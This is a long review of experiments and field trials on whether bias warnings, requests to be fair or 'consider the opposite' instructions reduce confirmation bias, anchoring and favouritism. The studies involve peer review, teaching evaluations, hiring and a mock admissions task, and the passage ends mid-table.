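Many people never consider how much to correct for a bias, because they don't think the warning applies to them. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) gave 24 Stanford students neutral descriptions of eight biases and asked how strongly they and the average American showed each one. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students gave themselves an average of 5.31 and the average American 6.75. The next year, 30 students compared themselves with their classmates, and the gap was smaller, with averages of 5.05 for themselves and 5.85 for their classmates.

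One of the eight was biased assimilation, a form of confirmation bias in which people judge new evidence by whether it fits their beliefs. Students thought they were less prone to it than the average American, but the difference they saw between themselves and their classmates was not statistically significant. The surveys didn't cover anchoring.

The students did not claim to procrastinate less than their classmates or to be less afraid of public speaking. People notice these failings in themselves but usually can't observe their own biases. Pronin (2007) attributes the blind spot partly to people looking inward for signs of bias, finding none, and concluding that they are unbiased. People also assume they see things as they are, so they think anyone who disagrees is biased.

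Another experiment by Pronin and colleagues comes close to testing a prompt that names a bias. They asked 91 students to compare themselves with other Stanford students on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average overall. The students then read that 70–80% of people do this, and said how an objective measure would compare with their own ratings. Only 19 of the 79 said they had rated themselves too favorably. The other 60 stood by their ratings or thought them too modest. Some were no doubt right, but only about 45 of 91 typical students can be above the median, so many were probably wrong.

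In a third experiment, pairs of students took a supposed test of social intelligence, and the researchers gave one student in each pair a made-up high score and the other a made-up low one. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the student with the high score thought the test more valid. This resembles a reviewer judging a method by whether its result is welcome. After reading about the tendency, students in these pairs thought their partner's score had influenced the partner's opinion of the test (4.30 out of 7) more than their own score had influenced theirs (3.57).

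These experiments measured whether people admit to a bias, not whether a warning changes their ratings. Someone might deny being biased and still take more care. The biases were also self-flattering, so people may be especially reluctant to admit them. Researchers have since tested a message about the blind spot on raters in a mock admissions task.

### Two conflicting studies of the death penalty

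The best-known comparison of a request to be fair with a more specific instruction builds on an earlier experiment about confirmation bias. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, recruited 48 undergraduates who either supported or opposed the death penalty. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it doesn't. The studies used different methods, and the researchers varied which method went with which result, so a student's preference for one study couldn't simply reflect a better method.

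Supporters and opponents each rated the study that agreed with them as more convincing and better conducted. They also reported that their views had become stronger, so the same mixed evidence had apparently pushed the two sides further apart. Lord and colleagues called this attitude polarisation. They attributed the biased ratings to closer scrutiny of unwelcome evidence, an explanation that would also fit the way Mahoney's reviewers treated the typing error.

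Later experiments support the finding of biased ratings more strongly than the finding of polarisation. In four studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial bias in how people rated essays on two controversial issues. They also found polarisation on the death penalty in participants' own reports of how their views had changed, and it was generally stronger among people with extreme views. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, published in *Psychological Science*, concluded that genuine polarisation, a move from a moderate view to a more extreme one, happens after people read mixed evidence but is infrequent. Some apparent polarisation came from people who started out neutral and formed a moderate opinion. In three large survey experiments, Guess and Coppock (2020) found no sign that evidence against people's views strengthened those views.

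The ratings matter more for reviewing, because a reviewer who marks down a sound study for its result treats the author unfairly, whether or not the reviewer's own opinion becomes more extreme.

### "Be unbiased" and "consider the opposite"

Lord, Lepper and Preston suspected in *Considering the opposite* (1984) that people judge evidence unfairly because they don't think of possibilities that conflict with their beliefs. If so, asking people to be fair should help less than getting them to think of those possibilities.

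Two experiments with 150 participants in total tested this. In the first, people again judged conflicting evidence on the death penalty. The instructions asked some of them to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror weighing all the evidence. The instructions gave others a specific check to make at each step, asking themselves whether they would have rated the study as highly, or as poorly, if exactly the same study had produced the opposite result.

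The second experiment studied how people test an impression of someone's personality. To find out whether a stranger is outgoing, a person might ask only what the stranger enjoys about parties, and so hear only evidence that the stranger is outgoing. Besides giving explicit instructions, Lord and colleagues sometimes changed the materials to make the opposite possibility easier to notice.

In both experiments, asking people to consider the opposite reduced the bias more than asking them to be fair. The death-penalty experiment measured confirmation bias directly, in people judging the quality of research, so it is more relevant to reviewers than most experiments on prompts.

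Participants' wish to please the experimenter probably doesn't explain the difference. A request to be unbiased makes the experimenter's wishes obvious, and Lord and colleagues describe it as the more "demand-laden" of the two instructions. If people had only tried to look fair, that request should have worked at least as well as the instruction to consider the opposite. The latter also reveals something of the experimenter's purpose, but the changed materials reveal less because they don't ask for anything.

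Pronin and colleagues' results suggest why the request to be fair is weak. A reviewer who already feels objective has no reason to change anything. The question about the opposite result doesn't require the reviewer to admit bias. The reviewer at the start of this report criticised a study for its small sample after it found that a therapy didn't work. If asked to imagine that the same study had found a benefit, this reviewer might realise that they had just recommended a study of that size.

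However, the reviewer has to predict their own reaction to a paper they haven't read, and can easily say they would have objected to the sample anyway. The instruction is also poor advice if reviewers apply it to every result, because some results, like a working perpetual-motion machine, deserve more suspicion than their opposites. MacCoun (1998), a review of bias in the use of research, argues that biased interpretations are sometimes defensible if people make the conditions explicit. A reviewer could follow this by scoring the reported methods as if the result were unknown, and stating separately that the result conflicts with earlier trials.

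The death-penalty materials had no correct rating, so the experiment could show that considering the opposite made people more even-handed, but not that it made them better judges of research. People could become more even-handed by giving a weak study that agreed with them the low score it deserved, or by giving a weak study that contradicted them too high a score.

### Warning people about an anchor

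Wilson and colleagues tested whether warnings reduce anchoring in students who said they knew little about the number of physicians in their town. Students received an ID number on an adhesive note, said whether it was greater or smaller than the number of physicians in the local phone book, and then estimated how many physicians were listed.

In an experiment with 58 students, Wilson and colleagues offered some of them a dinner for two if their estimate was the most accurate. The ID number still influenced these students as much as the others.

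In the next experiment, Wilson and colleagues gave 408 students either no ID number, an ID number without a warning, or an ID number with one of several warnings. The warnings explained that a number in people's heads can influence their later answers and asked the students not to let this happen. Some warnings also gave the direction of the effect, and one of these gave the wrong direction. The researchers also varied when students read the warning.

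| What students had seen before estimating | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| No ID number | 219 |
| ID number, no warning yet | 745 |
| Warning that large numbers raise estimates, then ID number | 487 |
| Same warning, saying that the ID number might have this effect, then ID number | 539 |
| ID number, then the warning about it | 501 |
| Warning that large numbers lower estimates (false), then ID number | 641 |

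Every group that saw the ID number gave significantly higher estimates than the group that didn't, and Wilson and colleagues conclude that the warnings were unsuccessful. On average, students who read an accurate warning before estimating were roughly 40% to 50% closer to the group without an ID number than those who had not yet read one. But estimates varied widely, and in the main analysis the groups that saw the number did not differ significantly from one another, whether or not they had read a warning. So the experiment shows that warnings did not remove anchoring, but it is less informative about whether they reduced it.

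The students did pay attention to the warnings. Those who gave an estimate first and read the warning afterwards lowered their estimates, though not by enough. Those who read the false warning gave higher estimates than those who read an accurate one beforehand. Wilson and colleagues thought that the students were trying to correct their answers, but had only their own theories about how far the number had moved them. These theories underestimated its influence. On a scale where 5 meant no effect, students rated the number's influence on themselves at 5.23 and on other people at 5.53. Even students who thought the number had no effect on them gave an average estimate of 365, well above 219.

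An accurate warning gave people two of the items on Wilson and Brekke's list, awareness of the bias and its direction, but not its size. A journal that warns reviewers about a colleague's score can't give them the size either, and it often can't give them the direction, because it doesn't know whether the colleague was too harsh or too lenient.

Reviewers know more about manuscripts than these students knew about doctors, and Wilson and colleagues found that knowledgeable people were less influenced by an arbitrary number. But the numbers reviewers see are rarely arbitrary, and experts are influenced by numbers that seem relevant. In an earlier experiment that Wilson and colleagues describe, estate agents valued a house more highly when the information pack showed a higher asking price.

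### Asking car experts what was wrong with a price

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, explain why it is hard to correct for an anchor by willpower. If someone asks you whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 marks, you consider whether it might cost about 40,000 and recall facts that fit, such as the price of a Mercedes. Those facts then come to mind first when you make your own estimate. Mussweiler and colleagues call this selective accessibility. Similarly, a reviewer who sees that a colleague gave a paper 3 out of 10 may think of its faults, and then score it with those faults in mind.

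On this account, a warning fails because it leaves people thinking of the same one-sided facts, and a question that brings up other facts should work better. To test this, an experimenter took a ten-year-old Opel Kadett to 60 car mechanics and dealers, nearly all with more than ten years in the trade. He told them that his girlfriend had dented it and that he wanted to know its value before deciding on a repair. He suggested a price of 2,800 marks to some and 5,000 marks to others, and asked whether it was too high or too low. He then told half of the experts that a friend had called the price too high (if he had said 5,000) or too low (if he had said 2,800), and asked what argued against the price. Finally, all the experts estimated the car's value.

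| Price the customer mentioned | Estimate without giving reasons | Estimate after giving reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 marks | 3,563 | 3,130 |
| 2,800 marks | 2,520 | 2,783 |
| Difference | 1,043 | 347 |

Giving reasons cut the influence of the customer's price by two-thirds. With only 15 experts in each of the four groups, the size of the reduction is uncertain (p = 0.04), and the remaining difference of 347 marks could be due to chance.

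Besides making experts think, the question told them that another person considered the price wrong, and in which direction, so some of the shift may be a response to a second opinion. Mussweiler and colleagues considered a related explanation, that experts were too polite to contradict a customer until the friend's remark gave them permission. They point out that experts who gave more reasons against the high price gave lower estimates. But this pattern was weak (a correlation of −0.39 among 15 people), and it did not appear for the low price.

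It's also unclear whether the estimates became more accurate. An independent expert thought that a dealer would pay 3,300 marks for the car and sell it for 4,500. Only the experts who heard the high price and gave no reasons had an average estimate within that range. The average for those who argued against the high price was below the range. This is only one valuation, but, as with the hidden self-ratings, a weaker anchor doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate judgement.

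### Reasons can push too far

A second experiment by Mussweiler and colleagues had no polite customer. They asked 31 students to estimate the probability that Helmut Kohl would win the next German election and the probability that Oskar Lafontaine would be the opposition's nominee. The students first compared each probability with 20% or 80%, which the researchers told them were random numbers. Some students then listed three arguments that the event would happen, some listed three that it wouldn't, and others listed none.

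Listing arguments moved estimates in the direction of the arguments, whether or not they opposed the anchor. Among students who considered the opposite, those who saw 80% and argued that the event wouldn't happen gave estimates 0.26 standard deviations below average, while those who saw 20% and argued that it would happen gave estimates 0.12 above average. The high-anchor group therefore gave lower estimates than the low-anchor group. Each group had only ten students, so this reversal may be chance, but it suggests that arguments against an anchor can more than offset its effect.

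Mussweiler and colleagues argue that people who consider the opposite need only be motivated and aware of the influence, and don't have to know its direction or size. In the car experiment, though, the friend's remark showed participants the direction. In the second experiment, three arguments may have been more than participants needed to offset the anchor. Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge that considering the opposite can make an accurate judgement worse if the person wrongly believes it has been distorted.

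Other research broadly supports asking people to consider the opposite. In an experiment by Chapman and Johnson (1999), which Mussweiler and colleagues describe, people compared the chance of a Republican president with the last two digits of their social security number. The digits influenced those who gave no reason or a reason that fitted the digits, but not those who gave a reason against them. In other experiments, similar methods reduced overconfidence and hindsight bias, the feeling after an event that one knew it would happen. *Magic of Figures*, a university working paper, concludes from the literature that financial incentives and information about anchoring usually fail to protect people from the bias, whereas arguments against the anchor can reduce it.

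None of these experiments tested people reviewing real work. The car experts came closest, since they were practising their own trade on a real car, but they were estimating its value, not judging someone's work. The students in the death-penalty experiments read short descriptions of invented studies, and no author would receive their judgments.

### How the instructions would read on a review form

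A journal could adapt the instructions roughly as follows.

| Bias | Request to be fair | Consider the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | "Reviewers tend to favour results that agree with their views. Please be as fair and unbiased as possible." | "Imagine that this study had found the opposite result. Would you give its methods the same score and raise the same objections?" |
| Anchoring | "Scores you have already seen can influence your own. Please don't let them." | "Before you give your score, write down what argues against the score you have already seen." |

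The wording on confirmation bias is close to what Lord and colleagues tested. The wording on anchoring is further from the car experiment, because the experimenter there told the experts whether the price was supposed to be too high or too low. A reviewer who has seen a colleague's score of 3 might take the prompt as a hint that 3 is wrong and give too high a score. Asking for one reason why the 3 might be too low and one why it might be too high would avoid the hint. It might also do less to counter the anchor, since a reason why 3 is too high would support an even lower score.

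The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Model Jury Instructions on Implicit Bias* combine both approaches. They ask jurors to decide without bias or prejudice, and suggest they consider the question "Would I view the evidence differently if the people were from different groups". The question concerns bias about race, ethnicity and gender, but it has the same form as the instruction to imagine the opposite result. The juror imagines changing one feature that shouldn't matter and checks whether the verdict changes.

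A similar question for image concern might be, "Would you give the same score if nobody could find out it was yours?" Lord and colleagues' experiments give little reason to expect this question to work, because considering the opposite helps people notice what they have overlooked, while reviewers may already know that they are softening a report.

Reviewers could also answer any of these questions without thinking, especially if they only have to tick "yes" to confirm that the opposite result would have received the same score. The car experts had to say their reasons aloud to the person who asked, so a form modeled on the experiments should ask for a written reason.

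## Bias warnings shown just before people rate teachers or job applicants

Many universities consider students' ratings of their teachers when deciding on promotions. Some have tested whether a warning about bias makes these ratings fairer. Unlike in the experiments on considering the opposite, people in these trials judged the real work of someone they knew. But the warnings were about gender and racial bias, not confirmation bias, anchoring or raters' concern about their image.

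### The Iowa State warning

*Mitigating gender bias in student evaluations of teaching* (Peterson, Biederman and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known trial, which took place in four large introductory classes at Iowa State University. Two classes were in biology and two in American politics, and in each subject a woman taught one class and a man the other. All four teachers were white. According to the university's *Calling attention to gender bias dramatically changes course evaluations* (2019), the paired classes covered the same material with similar teaching styles.

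Within each class, students randomly received either the usual online form or one with a warning, which was also in the invitation email. The warning said that evaluations influence teachers' yearly reviews, and that women and instructors of colour systematically get lower ratings than white men, even for equally good teaching. It attributed this to unconscious bias, asked students to "make an effort to resist stereotypes about professors", and told them to focus on the course content rather than on things like the teacher's appearance.

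Peterson and colleagues received 159 ratings of the women and 89 of the men. On a five-point scale, the warning raised the women's overall rating by 0.41 points (an effect size of about 0.5), their teaching effectiveness rating by 0.30 and their course rating by 0.51. The men's ratings changed by 0.12 points or less.

The evidence that the warning helped women more than men is weaker than it appears from these figures. A significant change for women and a non-significant one for men can differ only by chance, especially with so few ratings of men. A direct comparison of the two changes, using the estimates from Peterson and colleagues' main statistical model, shows a significant difference for the course rating but not for either rating of the teacher.

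The emailed warning may also have influenced who filled in the form, though respondents in the two groups had similar grades and a similar share of men. They gave similar answers about the textbook and class activities, so the warning doesn't seem to have made them more generous about everything.

### A promise to be fair

Lockwood, Vásquez Rodríguez and colleagues (2021), in *Testing Two Nudges to Reduce Racial and Gender Bias in Student Evaluations*, adapted the Iowa State warning for the University of British Columbia. They also tested a promise by asking students, yes or no, whether they would commit to "a fair and honest evaluation". Every student who saw the question and completed the form said yes.

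The trial covered 919 students in 41 course sections, taught by 30 teachers who had volunteered. Students filled in an online midterm evaluation and were randomly assigned to see the bias statement, the promise, both or neither. The main question on the evaluation was whether the teacher had been effective in helping them learn.

| Message | Students | Average rating of women, gender-diverse teachers and teachers of colour | Average rating of white men |
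|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 238 | 4.21 | 4.05 |
| Bias statement | 230 | 4.06 | 4.11 |
| Promise | 245 | 4.06 | 4.12 |
| Both | 206 | 4.06 | 4.28 |

With every message, the teachers it was meant to help received lower ratings and white men received higher ones. Lockwood and colleagues called the results inconclusive because no difference was statistically significant after they corrected for making three comparisons.

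The UBC paper gives no power calculation, but its results allow a rough one. The bias statement changed ratings of the teachers it was meant to help by −0.15 and ratings of white men by +0.06, a relative effect of −0.21. The test of this effect gave F = 1.40, so the standard error is 0.21 / √1.40, or about 0.18. A trial this precise has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.5 points. At Iowa State, women's ratings as teachers rose only 0.3 to 0.4 points relative to men's, and the UBC trial could easily have missed an effect of that size. But its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.56 to +0.14, so a gain as large as Iowa State's is unlikely at UBC.

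One reason may be that students who saw no message rated white men lower than the other teachers, so there was no gap in white men's favour to close. When Lockwood and colleagues analysed gender and race separately, women tended to get higher ratings than men, but teachers of colour got lower ratings than white teachers. Grouping women with men of colour therefore mixed two gaps that ran in opposite directions. The design was also flawed because students shown a message had to wait 10 to 20 seconds before moving on, while the others could start immediately. Some may have been annoyed by the wait and rated the teacher lower as a result.

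Before the trial, some teachers told Lockwood and colleagues that many students are convinced they aren't biased and would think the message didn't apply to them. Pronin and colleagues found this blind spot among Stanford students. After the evaluation, students who had made the promise rated their own fairness no higher than the others did.

### Trials in Ohio, France and Spain

The Iowa State warning both named a bias and reminded students that their ratings affect careers. In *Mitigating implicit bias in student evaluations*, Genetin, Chen and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned students at Ohio State University to see a message about implicit bias, a message about the high stakes of the ratings, or both. Neither the bias message nor the combination had a significant effect on scores. The stakes message on its own raised the scores of teachers from racial and ethnic minorities.

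Boring and Philippe (2021), in *Reducing discrimination in the field*, compared two emails at a French university with seven campuses, where students must evaluate their teachers. Students on three campuses received a plain request not to let a teacher's gender, age or ethnicity affect their ratings. Students on two others received the same request plus evidence of bias among the university's earlier students. According to that email, for equal exam results, women had a 30% chance of an "excellent" rating, while men had a 33% chance from female students and 42% from male students. Students on the remaining two campuses received neither email.

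The university sent the emails when students had completed about a fifth of the evaluations, so Boring and Philippe could compare ratings before and after. The detailed email raised women's scores by 0.30 points on a four-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.52) and left men's almost unchanged. The plain request had no significant effect on women's or men's scores.

On each campus that received emails, only a random half of the students got one. On the campuses with the detailed email, students who didn't get it raised women's scores just as much as those who did, apparently because students discussed it. A feminist group on one campus also posted the study on Facebook. The email may have worked partly by starting a debate, which a line on a form is less likely to do.

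The comparison between the emails may be misleading because the plain request had less of a gap to correct. Before the emails went out, women's scores were 0.19 points below men's on the campuses that got the detailed email, but there was no clear gap on the campuses that got the plain request. With only seven campuses, local differences could also affect the results.

Ayllón and Zamora (2025), in *Gender Bias in Student Evaluations of Teaching*, found almost the reverse at the University of Girona in Spain. They randomly divided 14,164 students into three groups and emailed two of the groups a link to a one-minute video. One video explained that people have unconscious biases, without saying against whom. The other explained that female teachers receive lower scores for equally good teaching and that the bias often comes from male students. Both asked students to avoid prejudice.

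The general video lowered men's scores by 0.07 points and women's by 0.03, and only the change for men was significant. Ayllón and Zamora conclude that the video narrowed the gender gap, but the 0.04-point difference between the two changes could be chance. The video about gender backfired among male students, who gave women scores 0.13 points lower than male students in the control group did. This happened mainly in nursing and in education and psychology, where men are a small minority. Ayllón and Zamora suggest that these students resented the accusation.

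The backlash might also be partly chance, since Ayllón and Zamora looked at several combinations of video, student gender and teacher gender. YouTube recorded only 1,238 views, so at most 40% of the treated students who filled in a form could have watched. If only viewers reacted, they would have had to mark women down by about 0.3 points on average to produce the effect.

The table shows the change in average scores after each message. Only the three changes labelled "significant" were statistically significant.

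| Trial | Message | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peterson and colleagues | Warning about gender and race bias | +0.41, significant | +0.04 |
| Lockwood and colleagues | Similar warning | −0.15 (includes men of colour) | +0.06 (white men only) |
| Boring and Philippe | Plain request | +0.13 | +0.10 |
| Boring and Philippe | Request with local evidence | +0.30, significant | +0.04 |
| Ayllón and Zamora | General video | −0.03 | −0.07, significant |
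| Ayllón and Zamora | Video about gender bias | −0.03 | −0.02 |

Only the detailed French email produced the same pattern as the Iowa State warning, but it was longer and quite different, and the French trial came first, in 2015. The UBC and Ohio State trials, whose warnings were closest to Iowa State's, did not reproduce the pattern. Peterson and colleagues had suspected that the effect would fade if universities used such warnings routinely and students stopped noticing them.

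### A video for managers about to choose candidates

*Behaviorally designed training leads to more diverse hiring* (Arslan, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports a related trial at a global telecommunications and engineering company. The company randomly assigned about 7,500 hiring managers to three groups. Just before shortlisting applicants, managers in one group received an email with a seven-minute video in which senior executives asked for more diverse hiring. The second group got a similar video that was about building effective teams and didn't mention diversity, and the third got no video. Watching was voluntary.

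The main analysis covers 10,433 job openings and 3,385 managers in the second half of 2022. It includes managers who never watched the video, so the groups remain comparable.

| Share of openings | No video | Increase with diversity video |
|---|---|---|
| At least one woman shortlisted | 24.2% | 3.0 points |
| Woman hired | 16.6% | 1.6 points (not significant) |
| At least one foreign national shortlisted | 20.1% | 2.7 points |
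| Foreign national hired | 10.7% | 2.1 points |

Arslan and colleagues planned to study gender and ethnicity, but the company could supply only nationality in place of ethnicity, so the results on foreign nationals were unplanned. Without the planned adjustments for features such as the manager's age and the job's country, the rise in shortlisted women was 1.6 points and not significant. The effectiveness video had no significant effect on any of these outcomes, but for most of them its effect also didn't differ significantly from that of the diversity video.

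The effects were mostly in the company's home country, which had about a sixth of the openings. There, the diversity video raised the share of openings filled by women by 5.8 percentage points and the share filled by foreign nationals by 10.6. Elsewhere the increases were under one point. Arslan and colleagues suggest that the message may fit better with the culture of a relatively gender-equal country, or that managers near headquarters may conform more.

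They had thought it important to send the video just before the decision, but the trial didn't vary the timing. Managers who hired several people received the video only for the first opening, and its effect was not significantly smaller for later openings.

The diversity video mentions that people tend to hire candidates like themselves, but it mostly tells managers what the company wants, asks them to list what their team lacks, and urges them to hire someone from an under-represented background. So it isn't really a bias warning, and managers could follow it even if they hadn't been biased before.

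### Correction, overcorrection or a wish to please

When ratings of women teachers rise after a warning, students may have corrected a bias, or they may have overcorrected and now favour women. They may also have raised the ratings because they could tell the university wanted them to, without reconsidering the teaching. A trial that measures only the rise can't distinguish these explanations.

This is a serious problem for the Iowa State trial because Peterson and colleagues don't know how biased their own students were. They compare the rise of up to half a point with a gender bias of about half a point in earlier research. If the students had been marking the women down by 0.2 points, a rise of 0.41 points would have left the women overrated by about the same amount. Peterson and colleagues acknowledge that students may have overcompensated after reading that others rate women too harshly.

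Boring and Philippe have the best evidence of a real correction, because they had a partly independent measure of teaching, the final exam. All students sat the same exam, and a teacher other than their own marked it anonymously after the evaluations. In earlier years students had done equally well under men and women, which suggests that women's lower ratings didn't reflect worse teaching. After the detailed email the gap in ratings shrank from 0.19 to 0.10, so on average students did not overcorrect.

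The change came mostly from male students, who on those campuses rated women 0.35 points below men before the email and 0.12 below afterwards. Female students had a gap of only 0.08 before the email and changed little. A general wish to please the university would probably have changed both groups' ratings, but the email had singled out male students, who may have wanted to prove it wrong. The effect lasted into the next semester, when students rated mostly different teachers. Boring and Philippe take this as a sign that students had learned something, but a lasting wish to look fair would produce the same result.

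They also checked whether the better female teachers, as measured by exam results, gained more from the email. The estimated gains were 0.32 points for teachers above the median and 0.21 for those below. The difference is too uncertain to show that students became better at recognising good teaching (a rise in sensitivity, d′) rather than only shifting their criterion. Exam results also miss much of what students value in a teacher.

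The hiring trial has no measure of quality. Women were 22% of applicants. In the control group, managers hired a woman for 16.6% of all openings, including unfilled ones, and for roughly a quarter of the openings they filled. So there was no obvious shortfall for the video to correct, though there could still have been bias if the women who applied were stronger on average than the men. Arslan and colleagues acknowledge that managers may have changed their criteria or complied with a senior leader. The company wanted a more diverse workforce, so the video met its goal either way, but the result doesn't show that managers judged applicants more accurately. To show that, a trial needs a task with an objectively right answer.

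### Applying the results to reviewing

Raters warned about gender bias can all adjust their scores in the same direction. But confirmation bias pushes reviewers in different directions, depending on what each believes, so a journal can't ask them all to raise their scores for a certain kind of paper. Each reviewer would have to notice that a result was unwelcome to them.

The detailed French email told students the direction and approximate size of the bias, which Wilson and Brekke thought people need to know in order to correct it. A journal might improve its warning in the same way, by telling reviewers that in Emerson's experiment, other reviewers scored identical methods about 0.7 points lower when the result was null. But a reviewer who had no such bias and added 0.7 points to every null result would overcorrect. None of these trials tested a warning of this kind on reviewers.

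The trials offer even less on anchoring, because none of them showed raters an earlier score.

These studies are more relevant to perception bias, because a warning from the people in charge can make people worry about their image. Students' ratings were anonymous to their teachers, but managers knew that the company could see whom they shortlisted. The video showed senior executives asking for diversity, and it had the largest effect near headquarters. Some managers may have changed their shortlists because they cared how the executives would see them. A trial could test this by sending every manager the same video and telling only a random half that executives would look at their shortlists.

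## Naming the bias versus supplying the criteria in a mock admissions task

In the Judgment Bias Task, people choose members for an imaginary academic honour society, and the experimenters know in advance which applicants deserve a place. Axt, Nguyen and Nosek (2018) introduced it in *The Judgment Bias Task* to measure favouritism towards good-looking people and members of the rater's own group. The results carry over to reviewing only by analogy, because neither kind of favouritism is confirmation bias, anchoring or concern about one's image. But the task has right answers, unlike the trials with students and hiring managers.

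### Sixty-four applicants and a photograph

Participants first see all 64 applications for one second each, to see the range. They then accept or reject the applicants one at a time, aiming to accept about half. Each application lists four qualifications: average grades in science and in the humanities (both out of 4), recommendation letters (poor, fair, good or excellent) and an interview score out of 100. It also has a photograph. Half the photographs show people students had rated as fairly attractive (3.45 out of 5 on average), and half show people they had rated much lower (1.50).

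The experimenters put all four qualifications on the same scale and add them up. Letters count from 1 for poor to 4 for excellent, and the interview score is worth a twenty-fifth of its value. An applicant with 3.5 in science, 3.7 in the humanities, good letters and an interview score of 70 therefore gets

3.5 + 3.7 + 3 + 70/25 = 13

An applicant with 3.8, 3.3, good letters and an interview score of 97.5 gets

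3.8 + 3.3 + 3 + 97.5/25 = 14

The four qualifications add up to 13 for each of the 32 weak applicants and 14 for each of the 32 strong ones. Participants know that they should weigh the qualifications equally, but they don't know the formula. Strong applicants are no more likely than weak ones to have an attractive photograph, so a rater who wants to be accurate should ignore the photographs.

People do only moderately well on this task. In one control group of 417 people, who got no prompt, 67.8% of decisions were right, or about 21 mistakes in 64. Their average criterion was −0.10 for attractive applicants and 0.02 for the others. At that accuracy, this means about 17 acceptances among the 32 attractive applicants and 16 among the other 32. So the photograph changes little more than one decision, and raters make most of their mistakes because the four numbers are hard to combine. When Axt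 and Lai removed the photographs, accuracy rose only from 67.5% to 69.7%.

Most people don't notice the favouritism in themselves. Across four control groups, 83% to 85% believed that they hadn't used attractiveness in their decisions.

### Asking raters to avoid one bias

*Reducing Social Judgment Biases May Require Identifying the Potential Source of Bias* (Axt, Casola and Nosek, 2019) reports seven preregistered studies, with more than 7,000 people, that tested prompts naming a bias. The applicants differed in two irrelevant ways, their attractiveness and whether they belonged to the rater's own group. Some participants read a request not to favour people on one of these grounds.

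Asking raters to avoid one bias reduced that bias by a small but reliable amount (r = 0.095, where 0 means no effect). The other bias hardly changed (r = 0.006), so raters who were trying to ignore looks, for example, still favoured their own group.

An r of 0.095 corresponds to an effect size of about 0.19, which is small, but so is the bias. In the control groups of a later contest, the difference in criterion between attractive and unattractive applicants had an effect size of 0.24 in one sample and 0.29 in another, so a prompt that eliminated the bias would have an effect no larger than that. If the raters in the 2019 studies were about as biased about looks, the request may have removed more than half of that bias.

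Broader warnings did worse. Asking participants to avoid many possible social biases did not consistently reduce bias, and neither did telling others that their judgements might be biased without saying how. This suggests that guidance listing a dozen biases on one page, like the Health Research Alliance handout with its thirteen, may not work well.

Axt's (2017) doctoral dissertation, *The Impact of Awareness on Reducing Social Bias in Behavior*, helps explain why. Axt found that four well-known methods of reducing bias each reduced favouritism towards attractive applicants. All four made people aware that applicants differed in an irrelevant way and asked them to be fair. When Axt tested the two parts separately, only awareness reduced bias. The request for fairness had no effect on its own, much like the request to be unbiased in the death-penalty experiment by Lord and colleagues.

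Knowing which feature to watch for helps in this task because raters can see it. Raters who learn that people favour attractive applicants can look at the photograph and be a little stricter or more lenient, but this does not make them better at adding up four qualifications. Axt and Lai's warning about looks reduced bias, but it reduced errors as well only when they also made people wait before answering.

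### Thirty entries that could not mention looks

In *A contest study to reduce attractiveness-based discrimination in social judgment* (2024), Roy, Jaeger and colleagues ran the largest comparison of such methods. They invited researchers to submit short interventions for the task and received 30. In 90% of the teams, at least one member had published on stereotypes, prejudice or discrimination. Entrants could study the task and the applications beforehand. Each entry had to take less than seven minutes, leave the task unchanged and never mention physical attractiveness.

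The first round had 11,196 volunteers, each given one entry or, in the control group, only the standard instructions. Roy and colleagues checked whether each entry brought the criteria for the two groups of applicants closer together (less bias) or raised d′, the ability to tell strong applicants from weak ones. With 30 entries and two outcomes, about three entries would seem to work by chance alone. Nine seemed to work, so they retested these and two others on paid participants, and four of the nine failed.

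The table shows the first-round effect sizes of the seven entries that were messages about bias. A negative number in the middle column means less bias, and a positive number in the last column means better judgement.

| Message | Bias | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| First impressions from faces are often wrong and cause harm | −0.11 | 0.01 |
| Faces grab attention but are irrelevant, so look at the qualifications | −0.11 | 0.09 |
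| People see bias in others more easily than in themselves | −0.09 | 0.06 |
| Automatic processes shape impressions of people | −0.09 | 0.07 |
| Unbiased selection fits your own moral values | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| Video in which viewers wish to be fair and plan how | −0.06 | 0.25 |
| Orchestras put up screens so that judges can't see the players | 0.00 | 0.04 |

Only the video's effect on sensitivity was significant, and it shrank to 0.08 in the second round.

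The messages may have had an effect that the first round was too small to detect. That round could detect an effect of 0.21, but removing the bias completely would have produced only about 0.24, so a message that removed half of it would usually have gone unnoticed. Bias was lower than in the control group for six of the seven messages, but it was lower by similar amounts for entries that had nothing to do with bias, such as writing about one's cultural background (−0.08) and a breathing exercise (−0.08). The most likely explanation is that the control group happened to be slightly more biased than usual, which would make every entry look a little better than it was.

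The failure of the orchestra message is the most informative. After reading about the screens, participants learned that they could cover each photograph with a hand, which would have kept them from favouring attractive applicants. Bias didn't change at all, so presumably few people did this. Roy and colleagues think that participants were too confident of their own objectivity, though they didn't check who had followed the advice. The message about seeing bias more easily in others, which drew on research by Pronin and colleagues, was meant to reduce that confidence. Participants had to answer comprehension questions to make sure they understood it, but they still judged much as before.

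### Giving raters a rule

Another eight entries concerned the criteria for admission. Three supplied a rule, and five asked participants to come up with their own.

The most successful entry was the "two out of three" rule. Participants read that irrelevant features visible in a photograph often bias decisions. They were then told to admit anyone who met at least two of three conditions: a science average above 3.3, excellent letters, and an interview score above 80. They practised on three applicants and received feedback.

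The rule is easy to apply to the two applicants above. The weak one has 3.5 in science, but letters that are only good and an interview score of 70, so they meet one condition and the rater rejects them. The strong one has 3.8 in science and 97.5 in the interview, so they meet two and the rater accepts them. Both decisions are right, although the rule ignores humanities grades and the rater does no addition.

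Accuracy was 66.5% in the control group and 79.5% with the rule. In the second round it was 67.8% and 80.3%. The difference is about eight correct decisions out of 64.

The table gives the second-round results for this rule and five other entries. The last two columns can be calculated from the acceptance and accuracy rates that Roy and colleagues report, because half of the applicants were strong.

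| Entry | Accuracy | d′ | Criterion gap | Strong accepted | Weak accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 67.8% | 1.02 | 0.12 | 69% | 34% |
| Two out of three | 80.3% | 1.87 | 0.02 | 78% | 17% |
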